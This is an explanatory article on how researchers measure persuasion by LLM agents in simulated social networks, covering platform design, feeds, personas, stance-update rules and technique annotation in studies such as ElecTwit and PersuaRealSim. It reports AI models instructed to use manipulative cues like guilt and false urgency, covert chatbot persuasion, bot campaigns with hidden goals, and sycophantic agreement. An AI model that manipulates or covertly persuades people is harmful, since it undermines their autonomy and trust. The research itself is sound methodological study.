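# Persuasion by LLM agents in simulated social networks: how it is measured and what the simulations can show

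## What a simulated persuasion study is and what it claims to measure

A simulated persuasion study is an experiment in which language models play the users of a social network. Some users campaign for a candidate or policy, and the others read and respond. The researchers measure what the campaigners write and whether the other users change position. The method borrows from mathematical models of how opinions spread and from experiments in which real people read persuasive messages.

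*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) is a typical example. It simulates a small version of X (formerly Twitter) on which two candidates compete for 16 voters, all of them language models. In each hour of a simulated working day, the agents can read a shared feed and then post, reply or like. Posts and replies are limited to 280 characters. The agents also keep diaries that carry over from day to day. Each evening they can vote or abstain, but at the end of the run they must choose a candidate. The simulation records every post, like and ballot.

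An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop. A program describes a situation to the model, the model chooses an action such as posting or liking, and the program keeps some memory of it for the next turn. The agent's persona is a description of the person it plays, which might include age, party and temperament. Its feed is the limited set of posts it sees before acting. A persuader agent is instructed to move others toward a position or a candidate. An audience agent, which some papers call a "persuadee", represents an ordinary user or voter who may be open to changing their mind.

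Stance is how much an agent or a person agrees with a single proposition, expressed as a number. For example, on a scale from 0 (full rejection) to 1 (full agreement), an agent that mostly agrees that "the city should ban cars from its centre" might have a stance of 0.7. Researchers measure an agent's stance with a stance probe, which is a fixed question they ask the agent outside the conversation.

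A treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment on propaganda in which about 24% of people who had read no article agreed with its thesis, against 47% of those who had read one written by a human. The treatment effect is 23 percentage points, not 47, because roughly a quarter of the readers would have agreed anyway.

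### Four quantities under one name

Researchers use the word "persuasion" for at least four different things:

- Technique use: how many recognisable persuasion techniques a text contains, such as an appeal to emotion or a claim to expertise. Anyone can count these from the text alone, and so can a second language model.
- Agent movement: how far the stances of audience agents shift during a simulation.
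- Human movement: the treatment effect of a message on people in an experiment.
- Real-world influence: changed opinions or votes outside any study, where people choose what to read and rival messages compete for their attention.

Suppose a persuader agent campaigning for a candidate named Rivera writes this post: "I've nursed in this town for twenty years and held the hands of people who waited too long. The figures are plain. Everyone on my ward is voting Rivera. Friday is your last chance." An annotator could tag five techniques in these four sentences: a claim to authority, an appeal to emotion, an appeal to evidence, social pressure and urgency. The post would then score high for technique use.

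Now suppose that every audience agent answers the stance probe as it did before the post, so agent movement is zero. The researchers then show the post to a thousand people and a post about gardening to a thousand others, and 41% of each group support Rivera, so human movement is zero as well. If the researchers never publish the post outside the study, it changes no votes either.

Experiments with people show the same gaps. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments at Google DeepMind, some on public policy, with 10,101 people in total. When the model was instructed to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear or false urgency, 30.3% of its replies on policy contained at least one. When it had only a hidden goal, 8.8% did. Both versions influenced participants more than static information cards did, but they did not differ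 significantly from each other, even though the instructed version's replies contained cues more than three times as often.

Agents' posts are also a poor guide to whether their stances have changed. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of persuader agents in small networks, audience agents' posts rarely mentioned the shifts that the stance probe detected. Simulations can also show change when people do not. Noels and colleagues cite a project in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would make people behave more sustainably, but the human participants showed no significant change.

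Even a solid effect on people in an experiment may shrink outside it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive chatbot conversation shifted answers on a policy question by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use shifted them by 1 point. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them.

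### Why researchers simulate

Researchers most often simulate networks instead of recruiting people to save money and time. Experiments on human networks need many people who stay for many rounds, and each network yields only one observation of network behaviour. Few laboratories could recruit enough people for even a fraction of the 4,400 ten-round runs in *Belief Cascades*, which tested every combination of four models, five networks, 55 policy statements, two campaign set-ups and two random seeds.

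Some messages are also too harmful to show to people. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they used invented investment funds and food supplements and debriefed participants afterward. A simulation has no participants to protect. Noels and colleagues describe safety research that gave target agents particular psychological vulnerabilities and then tested unethical persuasion on them, which no ethics board would allow with vulnerable people.

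A simulation also gives researchers control over who sees what. On a commercial platform, a ranking algorithm determines this, and outsiders have trouble finding out what it did. A simulator can keep an exposure log that records which posts each agent saw, who wrote them, and how they reached the agent. Researchers can use the log to separate agents that read the persuader's own post from those that saw the same argument in a neighbour's repost.

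Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that simulations could help where representative samples are hard to get, and could explore situations that never happened. These benefits depend on the agents accurately modeling human psychology, including resistance to persuasion, an assumption that Noels and colleagues state explicitly.

### From averaging numbers to exchanging arguments

Simulated opinion change is much older than language models. In the model that the American statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's opinion is a number, and in every round each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around it, usually including its own:

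$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is the opinion of agent $j$ in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the trust that agent $i$ places in agent $j$. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

In an example with two agents, A starts with an opinion of 0.9 and B with 0.1. In each round, A gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and B's a weight of 0.2, while B gives its own a weight of 0.6 and A's a weight of 0.4. After one round, A is at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and B is at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. After two rounds, they are at 0.676 and 0.548. The gap shrinks to 0.4 of its previous size each round, and both end up at about 0.633, which is two thirds of A's starting opinion plus one third of B's. A's starting opinion counts twice as much because B gives A's opinion twice the weight that A gives B's.

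The model is transparent, but it does not represent arguments, so a good reason and a bad one have the same effect if they come from the same neighbour. Persuaders could succeed only by being trusted or by refusing to change their own opinion.

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had agents exchange text instead of numbers. At each step, one of ten agents wrote a tweet, another read it and reported a reaction, and a classifier scored the reaction from −2 to 2. The topics had known answers, such as whether global warming is a hoax. The agents began with opinions spread evenly across the scale but drifted toward the truth whatever persona they had, and after 100 steps their average score on false claims was −1.33. They stayed clearly divided only when the researchers instructed them to dismiss contrary information.

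A later experiment compared LLM agents with DeGroot's formula. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents mostly reached agreement, at about the speed the theory predicts, but often not on the position it predicts. The formula correctly predicted whether agents would finish for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing among the three. The final position depended mostly on the topic. On bitcoin, for example, the agents moved toward opposition even when a majority started in favour. Yazici and colleagues attribute this to biases in the model, possibly from its training. In a persuasion study, such a shift could easily be mistaken for the effect of a persuasive agent.

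In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) studied deliberate persuasion between two agents, a Convincer and a Skeptic, both running on the open model Llama-2-70B-chat. The Skeptic opened with a fixed line calling climate change a hoax. The Convincer wrote one argument, and the Skeptic replied. The Convincer then asked, in fixed words, whether the Skeptic now accepted that climate change is real and caused by humans, and the Skeptic had to begin its answer with yes or no. The researchers took the share of yes answers in 100 dialogues as the probability of persuasion. They then asked people about the same arguments.

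The researchers repeated this for three levels of stubbornness in the Skeptic and ten kinds of argument, one plain and nine that each expressed a particular social quality, such as knowledge, trust, emotional support or conflict. More stubborn Skeptics were harder to persuade, as they should be. Averaged over the kinds of argument, persuasion fell by 48% from the soft Skeptic to the moderate one, and by a further 73% from the moderate to the hard one. Against the moderate Skeptic, only arguments that conveyed trust or support succeeded more than half the time. Arguments that conferred status, meaning appreciation or admiration, came next at around 40%, and those that conveyed factual knowledge came fourth.

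Crowdworkers saw pairs of the arguments and picked the more convincing one in each. From 2,016 such choices, Breum and colleagues estimated a strength $p$ for each kind of argument with the Bradley–Terry model, in which kind $i$ beats kind $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A kind with strength 3 therefore beats a kind with strength 1 three times out of four. People and agents both preferred knowledge, trust, status and support to the other kinds, but only people put knowledge far ahead of everything else.

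Breum and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that LLMs can simulate human opinion dynamics. The crowdworkers judged how convincing a text seemed but never gave their own opinion on climate change before or after reading, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as distinct outcomes, and Noels and colleagues warn that a message can be rated highly without changing the reader's stance. The crowdworkers also saw only arguments that had already persuaded the Skeptic. Length could also explain why some kinds of argument did better, since the most successful kinds were also the longer ones. Finally, the result of Chuang and colleagues suggests that when a model playing a climate sceptic changes its stance, it may partly be returning to the answer it would give without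 the role.

Later work still relied on human judgements but used a more natural setting. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had models answer real posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The posters never saw the models' answers. Crowdworkers compared the answers with human comments that had changed the posters' views, and in 83% of comparisons they thought the model's answer was more likely to change the poster's view.

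### Two aims that need different evidence

Breum and colleagues wanted to know whether LLMs can write arguments that sway people, and whether LLM agents interacting with each other can reproduce human persuasion. Persuasion between agents has since become a practical concern too, because agents now debate answers, divide up research and post on social media. Their influence on one another matters even if it looks nothing like human persuasion.

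*Belief Cascades* studies AI agents for their own sake. It uses 55 policy statements to make opinion shifts among the agents visible, and it explicitly does not aim to reproduce human survey results. A study of this kind can draw all its evidence from the simulation, without human participants. The researcher has to show that the persuader caused the shift, that the shift recurs across runs, and how far it depends on the model and the wording of the prompts.

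A different kind of study uses agents as stand-ins for people. Anthis and colleagues define this as generating data that can serve as if it came from human research subjects, and political campaigns have an interest in it. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of hundreds or thousands of AI-generated voters, and asks whether they give campaigns a clear picture of real voters or an illusion of one. Answering that question requires data from real voters. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, but they list obstacles to wider use, including sycophancy, the tendency of models to give excessively pleasing answers. Sycophancy directly threatens persuasion studies because an agent that agrees too easily looks just like one that a good argument has convinced.

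Comparison with people is also not enough on its own. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same persona in different layouts, such as prose or a table, and had them play a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Changing the layout moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. Ye and colleagues want stricter checks for stronger claims, with modest checks for a simulation that only suggests hypotheses, stricter checks for one that explains why something happens, and the strictest for one meant to guide policy.

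Whether a result counts as a defect depends on the study's aim. A 76-point swing caused by layout is a useful finding about the model for someone who studies AI agents or plans to deploy that one. It is an error for someone simulating voters, because a voter's behaviour doesn't depend on whether a researcher wrote their biography as a paragraph or a table. Similarly, the agents in Chuang and colleagues' study gave up false beliefs whatever their persona. This is evidence about how groups of language models behave, but it makes the agents poor substitutes for people who go on believing that global warming is a hoax.

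## Building the platform, the audience and the persuaders

Researchers who build a simulated platform decide who follows whom, what fills each feed, what agents can do and in what order, what they remember, and how long the run lasts. They also give the audience personas and starting stances, give the persuaders a goal, and choose a rule for how stances change. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides such choices into two groups. Some, such as the number of posts in a feed, change the simulated world, while others, such as the layout of a persona, change only how the program describes that world to the model. A result that depends on feed length, unlike one that depends on layout, may still hold for platforms with feeds of that length.

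Ye and colleagues measured the effect of several design choices on a simulated network of 100 agents, with 30 runs per version on each of four models. One measure was stance assortativity, which is near 0 when agents interact regardless of stance and 1 when they interact only with agents who share their stance. The agents' stances never changed, so the experiment shows how design affects who interacts with whom but provides no evidence about persuasion.

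### Connections

Some simulations have no network. In *ElecTwit*, for example, all the agents read one shared feed. Researchers can't use this design to study how a message travels through a network, but it does make persuaders easier to compare, because none of them can seem more convincing just by having more connections.

Most simulations use a follower graph, in which an account's posts can reach the agents that follow it. Researchers often generate the graph with the Barabási–Albert method. They add agents one at a time, and each new agent is more likely to follow accounts that already have many followers. A few accounts end up with large audiences, as on real platforms.

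Burmester (2026), in *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, used this method for PersuaRealSim, a Twitter-like simulator in which 20 bots try to change 80 ordinary agents' views on vaccination or climate policy. Burmester added the bots last, assuming that coordinated accounts rarely start in central positions. The bots began with an average of 0.1 followers each, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary agents. If the bots had been added first, they would have become hubs, and the same posts would have reached far more readers.

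A real follower graph keeps the platform's clusters and hubs, but researchers must still choose which persona to assign to each account. Assigning personas at random removes the correlation between friendship and opinion that helped create those clusters. PersuaRealSim's invented graph has the same weakness, because its initial connections don't depend on stance.

Connections can also change during a run. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists several simulators that allow this, including Unicoon and PolicySim. In PersuaRealSim, agents followed accounts 9 to 21 times as often as they unfollowed them, and the number of connections nearly doubled. The network did not split into camps, although agents could unfollow accounts they disagreed with.

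### Feeds

The feed rule determines which agents actually see each other's posts. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of true and false news. By default, an agent's feed holds up to 15 posts from accounts it follows and 10 from other accounts, with newer posts generally first. In one run with 161 agents, a few accounts attracted most of the likes, shares and comments, although the researchers had assigned personas at random. They suspect the feed rule, because an account that gains a follower also gains a reserved place in that follower's feed, which brings it more engagement and then more followers. Researchers looking for unusually influential personalities could easily have mistaken this pattern for an effect of personality.

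PersuaRealSim shows each agent up to six posts per step, drawn from followed accounts, replies to the agent, and a small pool of strangers' posts. The program ranks the posts by engagement and recency, with a bonus for followed accounts. Although bots made up 20% of the population, they wrote only 0.52% of the posts that agents saw. An agent saw about 1,200 posts in a run of 200 steps, so only about six came from bots. The ordinary agents still ended up close to the bots' position because of the update rule.

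Feed length seems to matter less. When Ye and colleagues changed it, stance assortativity moved by at most 0.015, possibly because agents give little attention to the lower part of a feed. In PersuaRealSim, agents mostly reacted to the top post, and reactions fell steeply with each position below it.

### Turns, and a worked example

If agents act one after another on a live feed, later agents see posts that earlier ones could not. A simulation can prevent this by saving a snapshot of the platform at the start of each round, showing every agent a feed drawn from that snapshot, and holding new posts until the next round. PersuaRealSim fixes the set of recent messages before the first agent acts and updates stances after the last one acts.

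Suppose a persuader campaigns to ban cars from a city centre, and five agents make up the audience. Ana follows the persuader, Ben and Cleo follow Ana, Dev follows Cleo, and Eli follows Dev. The persuader writes one campaign post before each round. An agent reposts a campaign post the first time it sees one, and otherwise writes about lunch. Feeds show only what happened since the previous round.

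The researcher compares two feed rules. One shows only posts from followed accounts, and the other adds the most-reposted post on the platform. Both rules give the same feeds in round 1 because nobody has reposted anything yet.

| Reader | Round 1, either rule | Round 2, followed accounts only | Round 2, most-reposted post added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | First campaign post | Second campaign post | Both campaign posts |
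| Ben | Ana on lunch | First campaign post, through Ana | The same post twice |
| Cleo | Ana on lunch | First campaign post, through Ana | The same post twice |
| Dev | Cleo on lunch | Cleo on lunch | Cleo on lunch, first campaign post |
| Eli | Dev on lunch | Dev on lunch | Dev on lunch, first campaign post |

After two rounds, the campaign has reached three agents under the first rule and all five under the second. If each agent it reaches moves 0.1 toward the persuader, the average shift across all five agents is 0.06 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second. The persuader wrote the same words both times but looks two thirds more effective under the second rule. An exposure log would show the cause, and also that Ben and Cleo saw the post by two routes.

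Under the followed-accounts rule without a snapshot, the campaign's reach depends on the order in which the agents act. If they act in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev, Eli, each repost appears in time for the next reader, and the campaign reaches all five in round 1. In the reverse order, it reaches only Ana in that round. A simulation without snapshots therefore needs at least a new random order in every round.

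Researchers can also let only some agents act in each round. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing the probability that an agent is active shifted stance assortativity by 0.07 to 0.11 in all four models.

### Actions

In *MOSAIC*, agents can post, like, share, comment, flag a post, follow, unfollow or ignore. The researchers measure influence through these actions and don't ask the agents what they believe, so the method is better suited to studying how content spreads than how agents change their stance.

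To compare the agents' actions with people's, Liu and colleagues surveyed 204 participants about their backgrounds, values and habits, and built one agent from each set of answers. The participants and their agents then reacted to the same 30 posts. People gave an average of 5.74 likes, 1.64 shares and 3.23 comments per post, and agents gave 3.57, 0.84 and 5.10. Only the difference in shares was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the agents closely mirror people is too generous, because the agents shared about half as much as the people did, and the lack of a significant difference in likes and comments does not establish that the two groups behave alike. The gap in sharing matters because shares are how a persuader's message reaches readers who don't follow the persuader.

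The agents also shared true posts more readily than false ones, whereas earlier research found that false stories spread faster among people. In a *MOSAIC* run with GPT-4o and no fact-checking, agents shared 450 true posts 84 times and 50 false posts twice. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models avoid doubtful claims. When the researchers combined fact-checks by a separate model with notes from the agents, likes, shares and comments on true posts rose from 346 to 7,123. One platform feature seems unlikely to cause a twentyfold increase among people.

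The way a program presents the actions also affects which ones agents choose. PersuaRealSim shuffled its list of seven actions for every decision, and agents still chose the first action more than twice as often as the action in any other position. Without the shuffling, this would have looked like a preference for a particular action. Most of the agents' actions were replies, whereas likes and retweets dominate on the real Twitter. Persuaders may also get more actions than their audience, or at least more encouragement to use them. In *Belief Cascades*, for example, persuaders write one post in round 1 and can then take any number of actions per round.

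### Memory, length and randomness

Without memory, an agent would treat every argument as new. *MOSAIC* scores each memory's relevance by multiplying its importance by a decay factor, and it recalls memories that score at least 0.3. Importance starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for each listed keyword in the memory, such as "love", "hate" or "angry", up to a maximum of 1. Decay starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each simulated day since the agent last used the memory. A memory without keywords therefore drops out after four days, and one with five keywords drops out after seven. In a study that compared emotional with factual persuasion, this rule could favor emotional messages before any agent had responded to them, by keeping them in memory longer.

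PersuaRealSim instead keeps short summaries of an agent's recent actions, its general observations about other users, and one sentence on how its stance has lately changed. That sentence goes back into the agent's instructions, so a recorded change in stance affects what the agent writes next. When Ye and colleagues varied how much agents remembered, assortativity changed by 0.06 to 0.09 in three models but hardly changed in GPT-5.2.

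The number of rounds can affect which persuader appears to win. On climate policy in PersuaRealSim, bots that imitated scientific authority produced most of their effect in the first 25 of 200 steps. At the end, they were 0.002 ahead of plain-spoken agents with the same fixed position, on a scale from −1 to 1. Measured over the whole run, they had a clear lead because they moved the audience sooner. Reporting the average stance at every step avoids having to choose one stopping point. Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because a step may give a turn to every agent or to only one.

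Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. *MOSAIC* runs its agents at 1.0 to vary their responses, and its fact-checker at 0.3. A random seed lets researchers repeat the simulation program's own random choices, such as those used to generate the graph, but the model's replies may still vary.

As with human networks, each run counts as one observation. Burmester ran PersuaRealSim 36 times, testing four bot styles and two control conditions on two topics, with three seeds each. The statistical test compared styles within a topic by flipping the signs of the three differences between matched runs. Three differences have only $2^3 = 8$ patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, and no difference between styles could have been significant, whatever its size. Six seeds would lower the minimum to 0.03, and eight would make significance possible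 even after correcting for all six comparisons among the four styles.

### The audience

Researchers can invent personas from demographic categories or build them from real people's answers. *MOSAIC* does both. For its invented users, it draws answers to 23 questions from set distributions; ages, for example, are centred on 35. Some personas also include personality scores, which need care in a persuasion study because giving an agent a high agreeableness score is close to instructing it to give in.

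PersuaRealSim bases its personas on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. Burmester selected respondents who used Twitter and posted about politics there, and turned their answers into short statements about age, religion, party and trust in the media. A language model then named the personas. It called 29 of the 145 distinct personas Emily and 28 Ethan, so even personas built on varied survey records can acquire a model's stereotypes.

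Survey records can also exaggerate political division. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from ANES answers and let 500 agents repost, comment and follow one another. They then removed, in turn, statements about the people and groups an agent loves or hates, its party, and its 2020 vote. The personas kept each agent's ideology and the issues it cared about. With full personas, almost no agent followed one from the other party. With all three sets of statements removed, the share of ties across party lines approached the 21.5% that an earlier study found among US legislators on Twitter.

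No version of the persona matched every benchmark. Removing the love and hate lists brought the agents' feelings about the parties into line with the survey, but left the network divided. Removing enough of the persona to reconnect the network made those feelings milder than the respondents' own. Michailidis and colleagues suggest this happens because respondents give a position on every survey topic, including ones they rarely think about, and the persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. They think personas built from interviews might help, because people in interviews talk about what matters to them.

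The exaggeration affects persuasion by changing which arguments agents see. Agents that never follow the other party rarely see its arguments, so their firm opinions can look like resistance to persuasion.

The layout of a persona can change who meets whom. With GPT-5.2, Ye and colleagues found that writing personas as prose instead of bullet points lowered stance assortativity by 0.19. Testing one agent at a time may not show the full effect. In their cooperation game, changing the layout moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against fixed opponents, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. With DeepSeek, the effect was smaller between two agents than against fixed opponents.

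Starting stances limit how far the audience can move. An agent that starts at 0.8 can move only 0.2 toward a persuader at 1, while one that starts at −0.8 can move 1.8. Researchers may assign stances at random, which mixes opinions throughout the network, or give network neighbours similar stances, which creates like-minded groups. They may also copy the stances of real people, if someone asked those people about the exact proposition.

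Burmester had the model infer each persona's stance. Asking for a number between −1 and 1 often put an agent on the wrong side of an issue, so Burmester prompted the model first for a side and then for a strength. This produced two opposed groups on climate but a cluster in favour of stricter rules on vaccination, possibly because language models avoid positions that go against a consensus.

### The persuaders

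A persuader agent may have an explicit goal, or it may just hold a strong opinion and post like any other agent. PersuaRealSim's bots have a hidden goal, a fixed stance at one end of the opinion scale, and instructions to write in one of four styles: emotional, populist, scientific-sounding or repetitive. They also take notes on what seems to work on particular users.

Two opposing campaigns, as in *ElecTwit*, make it easier to tell persuasion from the kind of drift that Yazici and colleagues observed, although the campaigns may cancel each other out. Burmester's bots always opposed the vaccination policy and supported the climate policy. Running campaigns for and against each policy would have separated the effect of the campaign from the effect of its direction.

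Whether the persuaders' stances could change mattered more than their writing style. In one control condition, Burmester replaced the bots with ordinary agents whose stances could change. On vaccination, the whole population settled just below 0.7, in favour of the policy, within about 30 steps. In the other control, the replacements also wrote in an ordinary style but held a fixed stance against the policy. In the run that Burmester plots in detail, all the other agents finished between −0.9 and −1.

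In DeGroot's averaging model, agents that never move, all hold the same position, and can reach everyone through the network eventually pull everyone to that position, even if there are few of them. Better arguments can only speed this up. Comparing persuaders with silence would therefore count an effect of their stubbornness as an effect of their rhetoric. Against the fixed control, the scientific-sounding bots finished 0.20 further ahead on vaccination, and the emotional bots finished 0.19 behind.

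### Three ways to update a stance

Researchers can use a stance probe, which asks the agent for its stance after each round. The content of an argument can affect the answer, because the same model reads the argument and gives the answer. So can sycophancy and the model prior, which is the stance the model gives without any persona, feed or network.

Researchers can update agents' stances with a formula such as DeGroot's. The agents still write posts, but the program calculates each agent's new stance from those of the accounts it has seen. Researchers therefore know exactly what caused every shift, but the quality of the posts has no effect on the stances.

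PersuaRealSim takes a third route and gives the decision to a separately trained judge. Burmester trained this model on 46,846 discussions from ChangeMyView, where posters mark replies that changed their minds. In discussions with at least one such reply, the judge ranked a successful reply first 39% of the time, compared with roughly 10% for guessing. During a simulation, it reads the new messages that reached an agent, and the program applies this rule for each message:

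$$\Delta = \gamma \, p \, q \, (s_m - s_a)$$

Here $s_a$ is the agent's stance and $s_m$ is the stance of the message's author. The judge estimates $p$, the chance that the messages persuade at all, and $q$, each message's share of the credit. The shares add up to 1. The constant $\gamma = 1.0448$ sets the step size.

Suppose an agent at 0.6 sees a bot's message among several from agents who are also at 0.6. If $p$ is 0.3 and the bot's share is 0.5, the agent moves by 1.0448 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (−1 − 0.6), or about −0.25, and ends at 0.35. If the bot's message is the only new one, its share is 1 and the agent falls to about 0.10, assuming $p$ stays the same. A rare message can therefore have a large effect when it arrives alone, which helps explain how so few bot posts shifted the audience so much.

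The judge determines only how far a reader's opinion moves, while the direction depends on the author's stance, whatever the text says. One bot answered a supporter of vaccination rules by politely asking for "a more balanced approach", and the program counted this as a message from an author with a stance of −1. Under this rule, a bad argument also never pushes a reader away, so the population tends toward agreement by construction.

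The step size may also be too large. Burmester set $\gamma$ using 1,499 discussions in which the poster had announced a change of mind, and the average shift in them was about half the length of the scale. Training gave extra weight to successful discussions, which were only 26% of the total, and this tends to inflate $p$. A set of replies with a true 26% chance of success would score about 50%.

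People who post on ChangeMyView are open to persuasion, and the forum rewards careful reasoning. Burmester acknowledges that this probably favoured the scientific-sounding bots over the emotional ones. The judge's worst errors suggest a similar bias, since it often preferred a long analysis to the short reply that had changed the poster's mind.

Burmester has published the raw output of all 36 runs and the trained judge, so other researchers can apply a different update rule to the same posts. That would be only a partial check, because each agent's stance influenced what it wrote next. A full comparison needs new runs under each rule.

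## Scoring the persuasive techniques in agents' posts

A run often produces thousands of posts, which the researcher has to turn into numbers. The most common method uses an LLM annotator, a separate language model that reads each post and assigns it zero or more technique tags.

The annotator's prompt contains a list of techniques with definitions, the post, and sometimes the messages before it. The annotator tags the post with the techniques it finds. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), a study of everyday advice from chatbots, allowed up to three tags per message. It also asked for the passage containing each technique and a short reason, which makes a tag easier for a person to check. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) allowed one tag per message in a set of fundraising conversations, so a message that combines guilt with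 statistics gets a tag for only one of them.

### The list of 25 techniques

*Among Them* (Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues, 2025) compiled a list of 25 persuasive techniques that later studies have reused. The study tested language models in a game modelled on Among Us, in which players discuss who is secretly an impostor and then vote someone out. The table explains seven of the techniques, with invented posts from a campaign to ban cars from a city centre.

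| Technique | What the writer does | Example post |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to credibility | Asks for trust because of expertise, experience or a good record | "I've driven an ambulance here for 15 years. With fewer cars we'd reach you sooner." |
| Appeal to logic | Argues from evidence, or from cause to effect | "Half this traffic is passing through. Send it round the ring road and the jams go." |
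| Appeal to emotion | Tries to arouse a feeling | "Picture your daughter crossing Mill Street at half past eight." |
| Vagueness | Avoids anything specific enough to check | "We'll help shopkeepers in the right way at the right time." |
| Distraction | Changes the subject | "Never mind the cost. Who paid for my opponent's holiday?" |
| Information overload | Buries the reader in detail | "See tables 4, 9 and 17, annex C, and all six traffic models." |
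| Self-deprecation | Plays down their own ability to win goodwill | "I'm hopeless with maps, and even I can see this junction is a mess." |

Several of these techniques overlap. An annotator could also tag the ambulance driver's post as logic, because it gives a reason. Distraction is often impossible to identify from a single post. "Who paid for my opponent's holiday?" is a distraction when it responds to a question about the cost of the ban, but it is a fair question in a thread about campaign finance. An annotator therefore needs to see what a reply is responding to.

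### An election among agents

Bao used the same 25 techniques in *ElecTwit*, the simulated election described at the start. The 16 voters ran on eight models from 2024 and 2025, and the two candidates ran on three of these: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. No agent was told to use the techniques.

Each agent's persona included 11 scores from −100 to 100, six for political positions such as economic policy and immigration, and five for personality traits such as agreeableness. Bao required the candidates to have nearly opposite scores, with a cosine similarity between −1 and −0.75. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of scores point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

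Each simulated day had nine hourly rounds, from 9 am to 5 pm. In each round, a voter or candidate had a fixed chance of acting, between 40% and 90% depending on the agent, and all the active agents acted at once. They saw the feed, the latest poll, their diaries and the news. Another agent, the "eventor", invented the news, and on days 4 and 8 it produced a scandal about whichever candidate was leading. The other agents had to decide whether to believe it.

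Bao ran 11 simulations at temperature zero, in two groups of six, with one run counted in both groups. In the first group, the three candidate models played a round robin with the same random seed, so each took part in four elections. Gemini won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1-mini won two and Claude won none. In the second group, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini faced each other under six different seeds, and changing the seed also changed the personas. Each model won two elections, and the other two were ties.

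Bao suggests that Gemini's superior abilities contributed to its success, but admits that the experiment is too small to rule out chance. In the second group, where the personas varied, Gemini did no better than the model it had beaten twice, so there is little reason to prefer ability over chance as the explanation.

The simulations produced 6,692 posts, 36,345 comments and 30,840 likes. The annotator assigned 125,254 tags to the posts and comments, including 18,126 for appeals to credibility. Appeals to emotion and logic were also common, followed by vagueness and distraction. Candidates relied most on credibility, vagueness and distraction. This may partly reflect the scenario, since a candidate facing an invented scandal has a reason to change the subject.

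The tags could not have revealed the most memorable result, which was that voters in some simulations began demanding "ink" from the candidates. Bao thinks they meant signed, written policy documents. One voter wanted plans for a 500-mile wall and for spending 5% of GDP. "No ink, no vote" became a rallying cry, and eventually most messages were about ink.

Tag counts are a poor measure of this kind of episode. They can show that thousands of messages appeal to logic or credibility, but not that the messages repeat one slogan. They also make the evidence look larger than it is, because agents that copy a phrase from a shared feed add a tag each time without choosing a technique again. Researchers can catch the repetition by reading a sample of posts from each day, or by grouping near-identical posts before counting tags.

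Bao also describes "kernel of truth" messages, which supposedly mix partial truths with mostly false statements. The published examples condemn a hardware shop for tripling its prices during a crisis. But the eventor had made up the news, and the simulation never specified which events really happened, so there were no facts to check the messages against. Among Us has such facts, because the game determines who the impostor is.

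### Why totals mislead

The 43,037 posts and comments in *ElecTwit* received 125,254 tags, or about 2.9 per message. If the annotator gave each technique at most once per message, about 42% of messages contained an appeal to credibility.

Bao compares models mainly by their total number of tags. Gemini had the most, both as a voter and as a candidate. Grok 3-mini had by far the fewest, and Claude had the fewest among candidates. But nearly any message can get a tag, so an agent can raise its total by posting more. Bao concedes that a higher total "more accurately reflects increased interaction with the platform" than a greater tendency to persuade.

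A small example shows how totals can reverse a ranking:

| Agent | Messages | Tags | Tags per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 800 | 2 |
| B | 150 | 600 | 4 |

Agent A has a third more tags than agent B, although B uses twice as many techniques per message. The researcher should report both the total and the rate per message, because an agent that posts more may reach more readers. But volume should be classed as activity, and the simulator already counts posts without an annotator.

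Longer messages have room for more techniques, which can inflate the number of tags per message. The 280-character limit in *ElecTwit* keeps this problem small. On a platform without a limit, researchers can count tags per word instead, or compare messages of similar length.

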